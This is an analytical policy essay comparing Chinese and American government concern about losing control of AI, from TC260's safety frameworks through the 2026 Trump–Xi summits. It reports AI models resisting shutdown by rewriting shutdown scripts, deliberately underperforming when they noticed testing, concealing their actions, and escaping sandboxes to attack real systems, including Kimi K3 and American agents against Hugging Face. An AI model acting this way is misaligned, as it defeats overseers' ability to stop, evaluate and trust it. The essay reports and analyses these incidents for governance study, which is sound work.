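At the April session, Xi called for self-reliance in AI. At a Politburo session on public safety in February, he had placed AI risks alongside natural disasters, food safety and cybersecurity. This made AI risks something officials must try to prevent, but left unclear whether the concern was deepfakes or a system that nobody could stop.

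Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April, gave some idea of what its members may have heard when he spoke at the Shanghai conference in July. He said that once AI controls its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rapid deployment might give a country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. However, he may not have said the same to the Politburo in private three months earlier.

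The Action Plan came out at the same conference, where Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI. It contains thirteen proposals for international cooperation, many of them unrelated to safety. Concordia AI was unsure that the plan would have any practical effect, partly because the conference issued it rather than the central government.

TC260's Framework 2.0 is the most substantial of the three. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe what had changed since the first version. TC260 now imagined a sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence before the system began to acquire resources and copy itself. It added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles and said people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", meaning ways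 to stop a system at once. (It does not explain how these would work on a system that resisted being stopped, which is the hard case.)

TC260 also used the phrase "loss of control" when it warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That is a danger of misuse, so simply counting the phrase in Chinese documents would overstate concern about AI acting by itself.

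Sheehan and Singer think that the framework's main audience was Chinese. Both versions appeared with an official English translation, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out China's diplomatic initiative on AI. But TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and ten days later it invited organisations to help turn the framework's method of grading risks into a formal standard. At the United Nations the following week, China promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. If Beijing had meant its warnings about loss of control mainly for show, the United Nations would have been the obvious place for them.

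### Development still came first

The AI+ initiative remained the centre of Chinese policy. The Government Work Report of March 2025, which sets priorities for the year, added large models and robots to the initiative. Concordia AI thought the stronger emphasis on AI was predictable after the excitement about DeepSeek. The report did not mention AI safety, but one of its drafters told a press conference that development should proceed "under the premise of ensuring safety", and the planning commission's report that month mentioned building safety into AI research.

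By the autumn, the Party hoped AI+ would also help with deflation and an ageing population. An official judged by how many hospitals and factories have adopted AI probably has little reason to think about systems more capable than people.

A comprehensive AI safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank gives more direct evidence of where loss of control stood among official concerns. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank thought such an event unlikely in the near future. Someone who holds this view can sincerely support every passage on control in TC260's framework while doing little about them for now.

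China's binding rules on generative AI still mainly targeted politically sensitive output. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the country's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms. No rule required developers to test a frontier model for signs that it might deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

A general AI law could have filled the gap, but in March 2025 the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that had become more cautious about new laws and was using TC260's yearly frameworks to keep its influence. Sheehan and Singer similarly concluded that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also thought the growing technical detail might give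 substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

### Towards firmer rules in 2026

In May 2026, the internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued the first policy to apply the idea of loss of control to products already in use. Their guidelines cover AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

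More important, China has started to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report, quotes Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, as saying that the agent safety standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If the new rules only make companies keep logs and limit what an agent can access, they will help with ordinary accidents but may do little about a model that hides what it is doing.

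Elsewhere, testing remained voluntary. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for its safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. Beijing moved faster on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, five agencies issued final rules in April, four months after a draft, and the rules took effect in July. Regulators who could write binding rules this quickly could presumably have required tests of frontier models by then if they had thought them urgent.

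Official Chinese statements became more urgent over the summer. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. American AI agents had done that to Hugging Face in July, but after K3's test a Chinese official could no longer treat the problem as purely American.

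TC260 then published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The two earlier versions described loss of control as a scenario about future AI, but this one also reports things that current models have done. Some refused to stop when a user told them to, and rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 doesn't name the companies involved, but the last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face.

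In the preface, TC260, which writes technical standards, warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict or control. It also calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, repeating almost word for word a general phrase from the Politburo's April 2025 readout.

Framework 3.0 is still voluntary guidance, and TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also lists American-style export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, mentions none of the incidents and refers only to new trends and challenges.

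Some Chinese officials also used "risk" to mean what the other country might do, as many Americans had after R1. On 13 September, the day before TC260 published its new framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. But the Chinese state also warned about uncontrolled models that week, so concern about foreign models had evidently not replaced concern about loss of control.

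### Which changes R1 can explain

R1 came too late to prompt the companies' commitments, the plans for CnAISDA, the first version of TC260's framework or the draft list of standards. It is also a poor explanation for the agent rules of 2026, because they deal with systems that act on their own, which R1 could not do. When the government revised the national emergency plan in February 2025, it included AI risks, following the Third Plenum's decision of the previous July.

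R1 most plausibly influenced what TC260 wrote about open models in Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. The government had generally supported open-source AI, and Sheehan and Singer call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that a flaw in a base model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer link these warnings to the rapid spread of Chinese open models and the arrival of reasoning models. R1 was the most famous example of both, although Alibaba and others had also released open models.

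TC260 proposed a weak remedy, saying only that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread. A year later it added that nobody can repair every copy of an open model at once, but it criticised closed models in the same passage because outsiders can't inspect their safety mechanisms.

It is harder to argue that R1 made Beijing bolder. Leaders pushed AI+ harder after R1, but there was no duty to test for loss of control that they could have removed, and the AI law had already stalled before R1. The theory that confidence brings tighter rules fits somewhat better, since new rules did follow, but the most relevant ones took more than a year, and by then officials had agents to worry about. The evidence best fits the idea that a strong home industry gradually makes loss of control a domestic problem. R1 was an early part of that process, though Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test was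 probably more persuasive.

### DeepSeek's own statements

DeepSeek signed the December 2024 commitments and then said almost nothing about safety for most of a year. According to Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively’*, nobody from the company spoke in public between Liang's meeting with Xi in February 2025 and November. The silence may be weak evidence of the company's beliefs, because officials by then controlled who could meet its managers and where some of its staff could travel.

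In its September 2025 Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, based on whether the model gives harmful answers, including when a user tries to trick it. The rating did not cover whether R1 would pursue aims of its own or resist correction. That was a reasonable choice for a model that could only write text, but it meant that DeepSeek's most careful published safety work was mostly about misuse.

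Chen Deli, a senior researcher, broke the silence in November at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society. He thought AI would threaten jobs within the next decade and that technology companies should then act as a "defender". None of the remarks Gizmodo quotes are about AI escaping human control.

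Gizmodo had some reason to think Chen sounded like "the literal party line", because two months earlier TC260 had warned in Framework 2.0 that AI would sharply reduce demand for traditional labour. But Chen might simply have believed it, as many people in the industry do.

By October 2026 there were signs of more relevant technical work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered how DeepSeek limits reward hacking in agents, a problem DeepSeek had met when training R1. Such work also improves the product, so a developer would have reason to do it even without worrying about catastrophe. In May, however, Concordia AI had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

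### Chinese readers of Western warnings

Chinese technology readers have shown considerable interest in Western arguments about losing control of AI. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four American essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat, did the study during a research fellowship.

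| Essay | Published | Chinese articles | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, on keeping the American lead | June 2024 | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter each other | March 2025 | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027*, a story of a race between the United States and China | April 2025 | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
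| *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's account of the main risks | January 2026 | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. About 85 percent took no position on the essay they described, and Duff found the summaries generally serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car was already over a cliff. Most coverage came from technology and finance outlets, although a state newspaper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

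Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent did for Amodei's essay. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that calls the Communist Party a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors were mostly censoring themselves, and that their readers were also more interested in technology than in geopolitics. As a result, Chinese readers often got the warnings about loss of control with much of the race framing removed.

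Duff suggests that the growth in coverage was "perhaps partly driven" by the DeepSeek moment, but the counts support this only weakly. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared about six weeks after R1, when excitement about DeepSeek was still high, yet it attracted the least coverage of the four. Duff attributes this to its subject, since deterrence between the two countries is sensitive and less interesting to people who follow technology. That is plausible, but subject could then also explain the success of *AI 2027*, which tells a dramatic story. Some of the attention to *Situational Awareness* was also unrelated to R1. It came about a year after publication, when Chinese outlets noticed how much money its author's hedge fund was making.

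## Did American and Chinese concern move further apart?

The American and Chinese governments' public positions on loss of control of AI moved further apart during 2025, and Trump and Xi still talked about the danger very differently in November 2026. It is much less certain that the difference in how much American and Chinese elites as a whole worry also grew. Nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after R1, so analysts have to infer that difference from speeches, institutions and rules. Analysts have reached at least four conclusions, some of which are compatible.

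### Wider in words

Singer and colleagues, who studied CnAISDA, come closest to arguing that the gap widened. They wrote in June 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks since R1, even as it invested heavily in AI. They said the obstacles to CnAISDA's work with the United States included the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety and doubts about CAISI's future. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* drew a similar contrast between the two leaders when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. It noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control.

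But Trump does not speak for all American elites. Alexandr Wang paid for the January 2025 advertisement about winning "the AI War" when he was head of Scale AI. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over vastly more intelligent machines, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, reposted the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei and Altman had already asked for a slower pace in September. If executives and legislators count as well as presidents, American concern probably rose at least as much as Chinese concern in 2026.

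These people don't make the rules. The White House has far more say, and it rejected binding rules while Beijing was drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which supports the view that the gap widened. But Beijing had still not required anyone to test a frontier model for loss of control, and the main duty that either government had removed was Biden's requirement to report safety tests. The gap between the two governments widened more in what they said than in what developers had to do.

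### Two governments in a hurry

A gloomier view is that both governments chose speed, so the gap between them changed little. Liu and Widder found that neither gave up on scale after R1. Singer and colleagues saw "unmistakable urgency" in the Chinese leadership's push for AI, and questioned whether its attention to safety was growing as fast. Transformer quotes Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who say they answer "Artificial intelligence is winning" when officials in Washington ask them, as they often do, who is winning the AI race.

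One objection is that the two countries sped up different things. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led push for AGI would require. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That gives China less reason to fear a runaway system than the United States has, since American companies are trying to build something smarter than people.

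But mass adoption is also dangerous because it could lead to passive loss of control. Some Chinese companies also aim for AGI, even though the AI+ plan leaves it out. The bigger weakness in the argument is that speed is a poor measure of worry. A government that fears AI as much as before may still hurry because its rival is close, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

### Is Chinese safety talk only diplomacy?

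Singer and colleagues also provide the main argument for discounting what Chinese officials say about safety. They thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, including those outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. If all Chinese safety language served this purpose, outsiders could learn almost nothing from it about the gap between American and Chinese concern.

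But Beijing also issued warnings at home, since TC260 seems to have written its 2025 framework mainly for Chinese readers. Singer and colleagues themselves took a speech by Xi as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. A government gives up little by issuing a voluntary framework, whether at home or abroad, but the same is true of the accord that Trump signed with six technology companies.

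Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about Americans. Before the September 2026 summit, according to Asia Times (2026), they and state media claimed the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Such motives are hard to prove, and an official can want an advantage and also be sincerely worried. A more useful test is what each government has given up for safety, and by late 2026 neither had given up much.

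### Elections, lobbying and runaway agents

Transformer's history of the race story gives R1 only a few lines and places the sharpest change at Trump's return to office. Biden's officials had wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, while several of Trump's doubted that AGI was close and wanted the world to run on American technology. On this account, the election and the companies close to the new administration explain most of Washington's change. The AI incidents of July 2026 came after the article but fit its argument, because the attack that brought attention back to loss of control was carried out by American AI agents.

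The US election, however, explains only the American side of the gap. China had no change of leaders in 2025, yet its officials wrote about loss of control in more detail. But much of the Chinese work was also under way before R1, so R1 isn't needed to explain either side's behaviour.

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI before R1. They held their first talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") recalls. These dates give little support to a better argument for R1's importance, that it made China worth talking to because Washington has little reason to discuss runaway AI with a country that cannot build it.

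### The remark from Shanghai

Transformer also warns that the race story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. For that to happen through safety policy, American talk of a race would have to weaken advocates of caution in China. China would then become less careful, and Americans would cite China as a reason to hurry, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in arguing against a pause.

The evidence for the first step is very thin. It is mostly a complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in July 2025 that the first line of the AI Action Plan made things very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. The speaker is unnamed, and Sacks's account was relayed in an article arguing that race talk does harm. The complaint also concerned the Action Plan, not R1, and Trump's policy of AI dominance predated the alarm over R1.

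Nobody has named a Chinese safety measure that failed because of the American plan. Two months after the remark, TC260 published a framework with more about loss of control than its predecessor. The framework might have gone further without the plan, but there is no way to check. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who is well placed to hear of such cases, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement", but offered this as a general judgment, without a specific case.

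Evidence of pressure in the other direction is easier to find. After Bernie Sanders held his panel with two Chinese scientists, he was publicly attacked by Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta. Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that legislators like Sanders were "walking right into it". Support from Chinese experts can be used against an American who argues for caution. The attack did not deter Sanders, who announced his bill to ban superintelligence a few months later.

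### The same question about new models

The Sputnik comparison outlasted R1. Liu and Widder write that every major Chinese release since, including Kimi K3, has led people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who is winning. In China, the Global Times used the phrase "DeepSeek moment" for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. After DeepSeek previewed V4 that April, the US government's CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

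Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described the debate on 22 July, days after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, which most later estimates did not bear out. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses.) Many in Washington saw three questions that needed answers:

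- how tightly to control access to the best American models
- whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States
- how to get other countries to adopt American AI

None of these is about loss of control, but one news article can't cover everything people in Washington were discussing. The day before, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described plans for the two governments' first dialogue on AI under Trump, with the risks of frontier models on the agenda.

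Kimi K3 did raise concerns about loss of control, but these came from its behaviour in the British sandbox test. That behaviour would have been worrying whatever K3's ranking.

### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. The agreement came two months before K3 and the attack on Hugging Face, so neither could have prompted it, but both gave officials more to discuss.

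In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices without a negotiated agreement. The exchange would cover cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls or open-source policy. The paper also urged both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials, because the Geneva meeting had stalled.

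Bessent's remarks before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September are the clearest sign that loss of control was on the agenda. He said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) ("Washington and Beijing open a communication channel for 'superintelligence' incidents").

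The leaders were vaguer. Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said that AI's development should be "always under human control". China's account of their talks mentioned jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026), which is a different problem from keeping AI under human control.

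The summit produced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
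| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council went on writing "AI". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A dialogue with that name could therefore deal entirely with present-day AI. (The new usage will also spoil any attempt to measure American concern by counting how often officials say "superintelligence".)

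Arab48 noted that the White House had not explained how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident it would be used for. The attack on Hugging Face suggests another problem, since a government can't warn another government about an incident that the developer needs a week to understand.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to a fuller version of the report,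 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This is a noticeable change of emphasis for Bessent, who had earlier defined the "real threat to AI safety" as another country setting the global standard. He was now talking about control over the technology itself as well as which country leads. The two positions are compatible, because governments can share testing methods without slowing anyone down.

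In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews put the contrast in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result concerned the armed forces. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted people to be involved in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control,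 and named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The military understanding is relevant to passive loss of control because it concerns which decisions people hand over to machines. It would do little about a system that gets around its operators, as OpenAI's agents had done in July and as TC260 had described in September.

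BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the other accounts of the summit do not confirm it, and Trump's remarks make it doubtful. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. News reports of the summit do not describe a formal session of the dialogue, although the State Council had announced one for November.

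The contest over chips continued throughout. Just before the summit, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Miller (2026), in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق* ("The next battle is the chip war"), estimated that these centres and smuggled chips might together supply at least half of China's computing power. He thought both governments had treated their trade truce as a calculated pause. The leaders left Shenzhen without extending the truce beyond 10 January 2027. They expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
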